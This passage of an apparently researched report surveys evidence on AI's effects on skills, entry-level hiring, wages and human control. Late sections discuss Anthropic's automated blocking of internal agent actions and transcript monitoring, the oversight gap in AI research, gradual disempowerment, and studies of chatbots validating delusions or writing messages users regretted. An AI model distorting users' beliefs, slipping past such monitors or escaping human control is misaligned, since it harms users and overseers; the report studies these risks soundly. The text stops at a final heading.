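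In a study of the same procedure, however, doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### What happened during the outages

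The customer-support assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sometimes went down without warning, which made it possible to see how staff performed without it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these outages, people who had been using the assistant outperformed those who had never had it. They also did better than they had before they started using it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

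This is the best evidence that people can learn from an AI that helps them at work. But outages are short, and the people who followed the suggestions most closely had chosen to do so, so they may have been keen to learn in other ways too.

The results may differ from those for the junior patent lawyers because the work is different. Customers often ask the same questions, so someone who has sent a good answer 20 times will probably remember it. A patent lawyer has to judge a new invention each time, and a good draft for the last one doesn't show the reasoning behind it. The support staff were also learning from suggestions based on their best colleagues' conversations, while GPT Base gave students answers to the problem in front of them. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly.

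### Small trials and large changes

Adding test scores to usage logs wouldn't be enough to show how AI affects people's abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from AI.

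An employer could switch AI off for randomly chosen staff for an afternoon each month, then compare what they can still do without it against logs of how each person had been using it. METR's experience suggests that some staff would object, but an employer has more say over this than a researcher paying volunteers.

Experiments are much less suited to tracking change across an economy. Researchers need about four times as many participants to halve the width of a confidence interval, and METR could not rule out an effect of zero even with over 800 tasks. Trials also take so long to run and publish that their results describe old systems. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, since people using agents no longer have to think about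 what to ask. But better models may also make fewer errors, so people would have less need for the skill to fix them.

A trial that compares workers with and without AI also cannot show how many workers the employer will want later, which depends partly on how much demand grows, as in the letter example. The employer may also stop hiring beginners because AI lets its current staff do the work beginners would have done. Those beginners would be in neither group, so the trial would not measure their lost chance to learn the job.

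## Whether the measures predict changes in jobs and pay

Payroll records, unlike experiments, can show when employers stop hiring beginners. Economists have compared these records and national surveys with the usage labels and exposure indices. The comparisons help test whether the measures can predict labour disempowerment, in which workers lose income and bargaining power as employers need them less.

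A useful warning has to come before any change in employment, wages or labour's share of income. High values of the measure also have to be followed by worse outcomes for workers, and there have to be few false alarms. These have been a problem for earlier measures. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent attempt to identify US jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

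### Missing jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their 2023 β exposure scores, then compares workers of the same age across the groups.

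Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (1 − 89/110). Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

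The shortfall comes from hiring. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But hiring rates for young people have diverged between the two groups.

As a rough test, suppose someone had used these results to predict that young people's employment would fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The prediction would have been wrong for about 30% of those occupations, where employment rose. It would also have missed the 40% or so of the least exposed occupations where employment did not rise. The index does contain information about where young people do worse, but a careers adviser who relied on it for a single occupation would often be wrong.

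### Comparisons within firms

A struggling firm may stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. If such firms also employ many young people in exposed jobs, the drop in hiring will look like an effect of AI in the comparison across occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore also compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts all its jobs by a tenth, both groups shrink by the same proportion, so the cut doesn't change the result.

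This method produced the main figures in earlier versions of the paper. The relative decline for young workers was 13% in data up to July 2025, and 16% in the November 2025 version, with data up to September. In the latest version, the within-firm results still point to a decline in the two most exposed groups, but their precision varies between samples. These results also changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations.

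The 19% comes from the simple comparison, so it can't be compared directly with the 13% and 16%. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months.

### Automation, augmentation and age

The exposure scores don't distinguish automation from augmentation, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with Anthropic's labels. For each occupation, they calculated the shares of related Claude use that were automation and augmentation. They then used a regression to relate these shares and the overall amount of Claude use to the change in employment since November 2022.

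The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, that is associated with a score one standard deviation higher. It uses labels from March 2025. An asterisk marks results that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
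| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

This is the best evidence that economists can learn something about jobs from the split between automation and augmentation. Occupations with more automation also have more Claude use of every kind, but the relationship remains when the regression controls for this. It also holds with labels from three later releases, which include API use. With those labels, the figure for the youngest group is −8.4.

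The labels, though, describe Claude use in early 2025, while the employment changes start in November 2022. By July 2025, the shortfall was already 15%, so most of the fall that the labels "predict" had probably happened before they were published. The β scores did better on timing because they date from 2023. A fairer test of the labels would keep the March 2025 scores unchanged and compare them only with later changes in employment.

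The overall automation share on Claude.ai was an even worse predictor. It fell after August 2025, as if the pressure on workers were easing, while the shortfall for young workers kept growing. The useful information seems to be in the differences between occupations.

Those differences depend partly on Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops, which mostly concern coding, as automation. Programming jobs would score lower on automation if feedback loops counted as augmentation. Junior programmers are among the workers who may have lost most, so this change could weaken the relationship. Researchers could check this by running the regression with directive conversations alone.

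### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Several things besides AI changed around 2022 and could help explain the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms had just finished a hiring boom, and many young workers had spent part of their education in lockdown. The next table shows how the gap changes when *Canaries* allows for some of these explanations. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds at firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

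| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates explain the gap poorly, because they hit industries like construction hardest, where AI exposure is low, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) had already argued that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell more. One weakness of the reply is that it measures sensitivity to interest rates using shocks before 2020, which mostly affected the production of goods. The rate rises of 2022 may have hurt office work in ways that this measure misses.

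The pandemic is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. A return to normal should account for only the first 13 points of that loss, which had erased the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 or so took exposed occupations below their 2018–19 level relative to the others.

The timing is still some evidence against AI being the sole cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that year, and few employers could have changed their hiring because of it so soon. Something else probably started the slowdown, though AI may have since prolonged it.

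Education makes the biggest difference to the estimate, which halves when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. The data can't show which explanation is right, because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates, so few of them are comparable to the most exposed ones.

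Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The fall for young workers in the most exposed occupations is sharpest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, which is some evidence that AI contributed. But those states may also have more technology firms and more expensive labour.

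### What national surveys find

ADP's clients are larger than average and their staff work in more exposed occupations, so the sample does not represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, with an interval that includes zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey data.

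Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the disagreement. Young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found similar jobs at smaller firms. If so, the 19% would be accurate for those clients but would overstate the change for young workers as a whole.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for effects on unemployment, using the monthly Current Population Survey. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none, and found no significant difference in how unemployment had changed since late 2022. For workers aged 22 to 25, they also measured the share who started a new job each month. Entry into the least exposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while entry into the most exposed ones fell. The average fall since ChatGPT's release was 14%, which was just barely statistically significant, and there was no such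 fall for older workers. (TechInformed notes that Anthropic later corrected the chart, which had the labels for the two groups reversed.)

The lack of a rise in unemployment doesn't contradict *Canaries*, because the survey can detect only a difference of about one percentage point. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8% of workers in exposed occupations, and 19% of the jobs they would have had are missing, which is about 1.5% of the workforce in those occupations. If half of the people who missed out took other jobs or went back to study, unemployment would rise by about 0.75 points, too little for the survey to detect. Many new entrants also have no previous occupation to record, so the survey can't count them as unemployed programmers or clerks.

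The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has a similar problem with its tracking. Its first study examined whether the mix of occupations in the US had changed unusually since ChatGPT's release. The Lab reasoned that automation at scale would shrink the most vulnerable jobs. The study found broad stability over 33 months, according to the team's article for Brookings. In October 2026, the Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

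These results are good evidence against mass displacement, but they come from analyses that weren't designed to detect job losses among beginners. In the ADP data, 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If young workers are 8% of all employees, an 11% fall in the number of them working in those groups changes the occupation of only about half a percent of the workforce.

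Researchers in Denmark can test this more precisely because they can link workers' survey answers about AI to official pay records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard did this for about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. They surveyed people who had jobs in late 2023 and 2024, before most people used agents. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the pay and hours of existing staff than about the prospects of first-time job seekers.

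### Graduates in 2026

Two papers from September 2026 have findings about new graduates that seem to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment from June to August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when AI use at work was widespread enough to have a visible effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise.

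By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates with the most exposed degrees, employment soon after graduation had fallen by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Both can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but doesn't add to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also cover graduates as a whole, and a loss among the most exposed may be too small to change the average. An indicator based on earnings by degree would have detected losses that one based on unemployment would have missed, but only after the graduates had lost income.

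### Pay and labour's share of income

*Canaries* found little change in base pay. For example, young people's starting pay has no clear relationship with exposure. This is consistent with the fall in graduates' earnings, because payroll records for exposed jobs include only people who got those jobs. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the most exposed, well-paid occupations.

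Stable pay doesn't show that workers have kept their bargaining power. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a weaker position may first appear as smaller bonuses or rises. Threatening to resign also gives workers less leverage if the firm no longer plans to replace people who leave, and this can be true for years before anyone's pay changes.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports the opposite pattern to *Canaries*. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations using Anthropic's usage data and found 6.7% slower real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed ones, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting staff. But the wage slowdown was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and it was not significant for top earners.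 Many service jobs, such as cooking and bartending, hardly appear in the usage data. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, so the end of that boom may be a better explanation than AI.

None of these studies measures labour's share of income, which may matter more for workers' long-run position than either jobs or wages. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study of firms' spending, offers a hint. It found that the businesses most exposed to AI spent about $0.03 on it for each dollar of labour they gave up. If a firm with $100 of revenue and $60 of labour costs replaced $10 of that labour on these terms, it would spend $50 on labour and 30 cents on AI. Labour's share of its revenue would fall from 60% to 50% unless it cut its prices or hired people for other work. Stevens warns that substitution inside firms doesn't show what happens to total employment,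 which also depends on demand, as in the letter example.

### Why the users who delegate most are optimistic

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with higher automation shares were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work covered, including autonomy and meaning. Anthropic calculated each respondent's share from up to 20 sessions between mid-May and early June 2026. The relationship was strongest for pay and for finding a new job. This is the opposite of what might be expected if delegating to AI were a sign that workers' prospects were worsening.

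Each person's automation share is imprecise because it is estimated from a sample of their sessions. For someone who automates half their sessions, the standard error is 11 percentage points with a sample of 20 and 22 points with the minimum sample of five. Such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they can't easily explain the optimism.

Selection is a more plausible explanation. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic tested this by controlling for how long people had used Claude, which hardly changed the results. But time since signing up is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and some people sign up early because they are worried. The survey also reached only people who use Claude regularly and chose to answer, so it would miss a translator who lost most of their clients to AI and stopped using it.

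Even if delegation does make individual workers better off, their optimism may not be justified for workers as a group. If one accountant in an office of ten uses AI to do twice as much work, that accountant will probably get a rise. If all ten do the same and the number of clients stays constant, the office needs only five of them. Each accountant is right about having become more productive, but can't infer from that how many accountants the firm will want.

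Respondents' worries about other people fit the payroll data better. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 users, the share who perceived a threat to their job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point rise in their occupation's observed exposure. A person's occupation and their own style of use thus give opposite predictions. Anthropic could find out which is more accurate by asking the same respondents a year later what had happened to their pay and jobs.

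### Jobs that nobody advertises

Employers describe the same pattern that appears in the payroll data. For *Working with AI*, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and heard about few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring. (Microsoft's study of Copilot has the same title.) Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated their position. Most of the reductions came from growing without adding staff, and about a third from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

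The companies are all Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for their variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*), so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for US firms in general. Managers may also prefer to credit AI for a hiring freeze they imposed because business was slow. Still, the interviews are consistent with the fall in the share of juniors among Anthropic's own technical hires. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

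If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year and AI lets it manage with 10% fewer people, it can shrink by that much in eight months without dismissing anyone. Contractors may go even sooner. Faisal reports that they were the first affected by the cuts, especially those offshore. US payroll datasets do not count contractors in other countries, so data used for early warning of job losses may omit the first workers to lose income.

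Usage logs can also miss these losses, or even make them look like augmentation. One company in the interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves with AI. An executive's back-and-forth with Claude over a query would probably count as augmentation, and the logs would contain no conversation from the analyst the company didn't hire.

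The automation share can also fall because workers have lost their jobs. Suppose ten insurance clerks each have 20 chats a week with an AI, and half of those chats are automated. The insurer then builds software that handles ordinary claims through an API and keeps two clerks for the difficult ones. The two clerks still have 20 chats each, but only 30% are automated, because difficult claims need more discussion.

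| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 2 |
| Chats a week | 200 | 40 |
| Automated chats | 100 | 12 |
| Automation share in chat | 50% | 30% |

The insurer has cut eight of its ten clerks, yet its chat data look more collaborative than before. Its API traffic would have risen, but API records don't show who used to handle the claims. A sudden fall in the number of people using AI for a task might be a better warning of job losses than the automation share, though people also stop using a product when they switch to a competitor.

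### What official data could add

Each official US data source lacks something needed to answer this question. The Current Population Survey is monthly and records age and occupation, but it has too few young workers in each occupation to give reliable results. The American Community Survey is larger but annual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau paper by Tucker that used administrative records covering most US jobs and found a similar pattern to theirs by age and industry. This is valuable support, but grouping workers by industry doesn't separate occupations, so an insurer's young programmers are counted with its young receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ideal data would be frequent records of every worker, including age and occupation.

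The US could get much closer to this without a new survey. Employers already report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance systems every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, researchers could see within a few months which occupations had slower hiring. To tell whether AI was the cause, they would also need to know which firms use AI and for what. They can't learn this from ADP's data, because ADP removes firms' identities before sharing the records.

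Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation contributed. Companies described few layoffs in the interviews, so the answers won't reflect most of the effect on jobs. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report when they lay people off or decide not to fill a job because of AI.

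Such reports would be most reliable where a firm had a written plan to compare with. Neely describes one company that cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent took over the checking. The company could easily report that figure. A firm that grows for three years without considering hiring has no number to report, and a firm that fears bad publicity can give another reason for leaving a post empty. Regulators could reduce both problems by collecting planned and actual headcount by occupation and seniority from every large employer, whether or not it mentions AI. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI heavily with those that don't.

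## Whether the measures warn of lost human control

Workers may lose influence as well as pay when employers need them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does that work instead, people could lose their influence over these institutions even if no AI system ever rebels.

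### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also influence institutions without trying, because institutions depend on their labour and thought. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People therefore do much of the work of production and, by spending what they earn, decide much of what gets produced.

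AI that replaced workers would weaken both kinds of influence. A strike has little force against a company that can run without the strikers. Consumers who earn less have less influence over what gets produced. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Competition would drive the change, since a firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't. Firms that profited could also spend money to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people.

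This could happen even as people grow richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, but people's share of income falls from 100% to 20%. Their income doubles, but they direct only a fifth of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other work, while AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on that forecast, because institutions will still need people if even a few essential tasks can't be done without them.

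People might also notice what was happening and stop it, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies would use their wealth to resist, and that AI could give states more power over what citizens believe. That is a reason to expect that stopping it would be hard, but not that people would fail. Retired people keep much of their political influence without working, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But they live in countries that depend on other people's labour, so their case doesn't settle the question.

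*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A recession or a political revolt over lost jobs could cut investment in AI and slow both trends.

No economy has ever run without people's work, so nobody can test the argument directly. But it does give a reason to measure how far institutions still depend on people. Labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue from wages reflect that dependence more closely than anything in a conversation log.

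### Delegating without losing control

A person who delegates a task can keep control of it if they can understand, check, reverse and stop the work, but the automation share doesn't measure whether they can do any of these things.

| | Someone checks the work | Nobody checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegated** | An accountant has an agent match a year of invoices to payments, then compares the totals with the bank's before filing anything | An agent pays a firm's suppliers every night, and nobody looks at the payments |
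| **Collaborative** | An editor goes through a report with a chatbot and rejects changes that alter its meaning | Someone asks a chatbot over 40 messages who is right in a quarrel, accepts every verdict and ends the relationship |

The automation share separates the rows of this table, but control depends mostly on the columns. Suppose a team delegates 40 of its 100 tasks to AI and works with AI on the other 60. It checks 30 tasks from each group, leaving 40 unchecked. A year later, it delegates 60 tasks and checks 55 of them, plus 25 of the other 40. The automation share has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of unchecked tasks has fallen from 40 to 20.

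The quarrel shows the opposite error. If Anthropic's classifier labelled that chat at all, the label would probably be learning or validation, which both count as augmentation. The chat might rate as human-led on the Human Agency Scale, because the user supplies all the facts.

Checking also does little good if it comes too late. The accountant can correct a mistake before filing, but the firm may never recover a payment to a fraudster. A firm that has let its bookkeepers go can switch off its agent only if it can find someone else to keep the books. Some developers refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to work without AI, which suggests that even people with the skills may be reluctant to go back.

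### Chats in which people defer to AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of deference in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower this person by convincing them that the forest is scrubland, pressing them to put economic needs first, or drafting a public comment that misrepresents their view.

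Because transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | AI validates questionable beliefs | AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | User regularly asks AI to rule on right and wrong | User systematically hands moral judgement to AI |
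| Action distortion | User delegates some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Opus rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two types were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

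The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Feedback loops, which count as automation, are also most common in software development. The subjects with a high automation share can therefore differ from those with a high rate of deference, even in the same data.

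Some users had apparently already come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs of having acted against their own values. Several had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once. Most people in that position probably never return to tell the chatbot, so these rates may be too low.

However, classification errors could make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly rated just 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe for reality distortion, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test is easy to pass, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

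Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This rise is more worrying than the share itself. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around May, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse while its satisfaction figures improved.

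It is hard to say what rate should count as an alarm, because a tiny share of conversations can still be a large number. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is about 76,000 conversations. A doubling of the rate between random samples, measured with the same classifier, would be a clearer signal than any fixed level, but only Anthropic can draw such samples from Claude.

The measure would also miss much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference or deskilling as disempowerment in itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still chooses where to go. By the same reasoning, a company could hand all its purchasing to an agent without affecting the rate. The two problems might still be connected. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people. If the people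 in those teams mostly defer, a growing share of society's work could reflect values that nobody in the team holds.

### What people do with output when mistakes are costly

In the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues asked Claude to sort tasks into four levels based on whether mistakes could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm it could do. The share of conversations in which users mainly reworked Claude's output rose from 46% at the lowest level to 60% at the third, then fell to 52% at the highest, which covers irreversible tasks and those with major public, financial or legal consequences.

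Shao and colleagues warn that human oversight may be weakening "precisely where it matters most". The top level contains roughly 20,000 conversations, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the users may have been checking in another way. The share who mainly asked Claude to explain its output or give more detail rose from 11% at the third level to 21% at the top level. Each conversation has only one label, so a user who spends more of a chat asking questions can move out of the "reworked" group without becoming less careful.

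The kind of task also changes with the stakes. About a quarter of legal and financial conversations were at the highest level of stakes, more than in any other field. A tenant who asks what a lease clause means can't rewrite the lease, but has some control by understanding it before signing.

A rise in unchanged use of high-stakes output would be a better warning. The share used unchanged was lower for high-stakes output than for the other three levels, which is mildly reassuring, although the label is partly a guess. The figures cover only two weeks, so they can't show a trend. The Stanford team would need Anthropic to run the questions again to look for one.

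### How much AI research AI leads

Loss of control could be especially damaging inside AI companies, because faults in their research can end up in the next generation of models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of this research as understanding it and exercising informed control over it. They most want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

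The gap can grow even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose staff can properly review 1,000 code changes a week, and AI raises the number that need review from 1,000 to 3,000. The gap grows from zero to 2,000 changes a week. AI can also narrow the gap, for example by making fewer mistakes or helping people find them.

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each task on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research institute Epoch AI. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from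 less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that none of the work was fully autonomous.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how fast the work changed, because AI "leads" a task only when it does most of the work. Suppose AI's contribution rises from 45% to 55% in a quarter of tasks and stays the same in the rest. The share of tasks that AI leads then rises by 25 percentage points, but AI's contribution to the work as a whole rises by only 2.5 points. Claude's ratings of its own role could also be too high or too low.

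More importantly, the index measures delegation, and its definition of "leads" assumes that a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The definition doesn't require the person to understand those outputs, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They call approval without comprehension meaningless, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The volume of output alone makes such approval hard to avoid, since reading everything their agents write would take Anthropic's non-technical staff half the working week.

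Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which such measures of automation would trigger limits. People could stop understanding the research long before the first fully autonomous task, so that milestone may come too late to serve as an alarm.

Anthropic's monitoring figures bear more directly on human control. According to Reuters, around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. An automated system screened every action before it was taken and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that a second system, which checks transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. People therefore see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so control depends heavily on whether the automated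 systems work.

The number of blocked actions can't show whether the measures warn of lost human control. If that number halved, the agents might be attempting half as many harmful actions, or the system that blocks them might be missing half of those it used to catch.

### An alarm at twice the normal speed

Anthropic's safety policy sets an alarm level for the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that level is reached when the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Faster progress leaves people less time to understand each step, though it isn't itself a loss of control.

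Oversight may need to grow by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that better models come from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

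speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, "twice as fast" could mean that each researcher has about ten times as much work to check.

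METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how close the company was to this level. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

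The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A warning level of 2 is hard to use when reasonable methods produce estimates both above and below it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already reached the level.

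In its public report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

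If the July models had reached the level, the public learned of it about four months late. If progress doubled in speed, even the 11 weeks of METR's assessment would be long enough for progress that used to take 22 weeks. Including expected progress in the definition is a sensible way to get an earlier warning, but it makes the warning depend on the company's own forecasts.

Outsiders have little evidence they can use to challenge those forecasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. METR saw such evidence, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

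Asking staff is easier than analysing internal data, but less reliable. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey of how employees used its models gave little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its earlier findings that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

### Testing oversight directly

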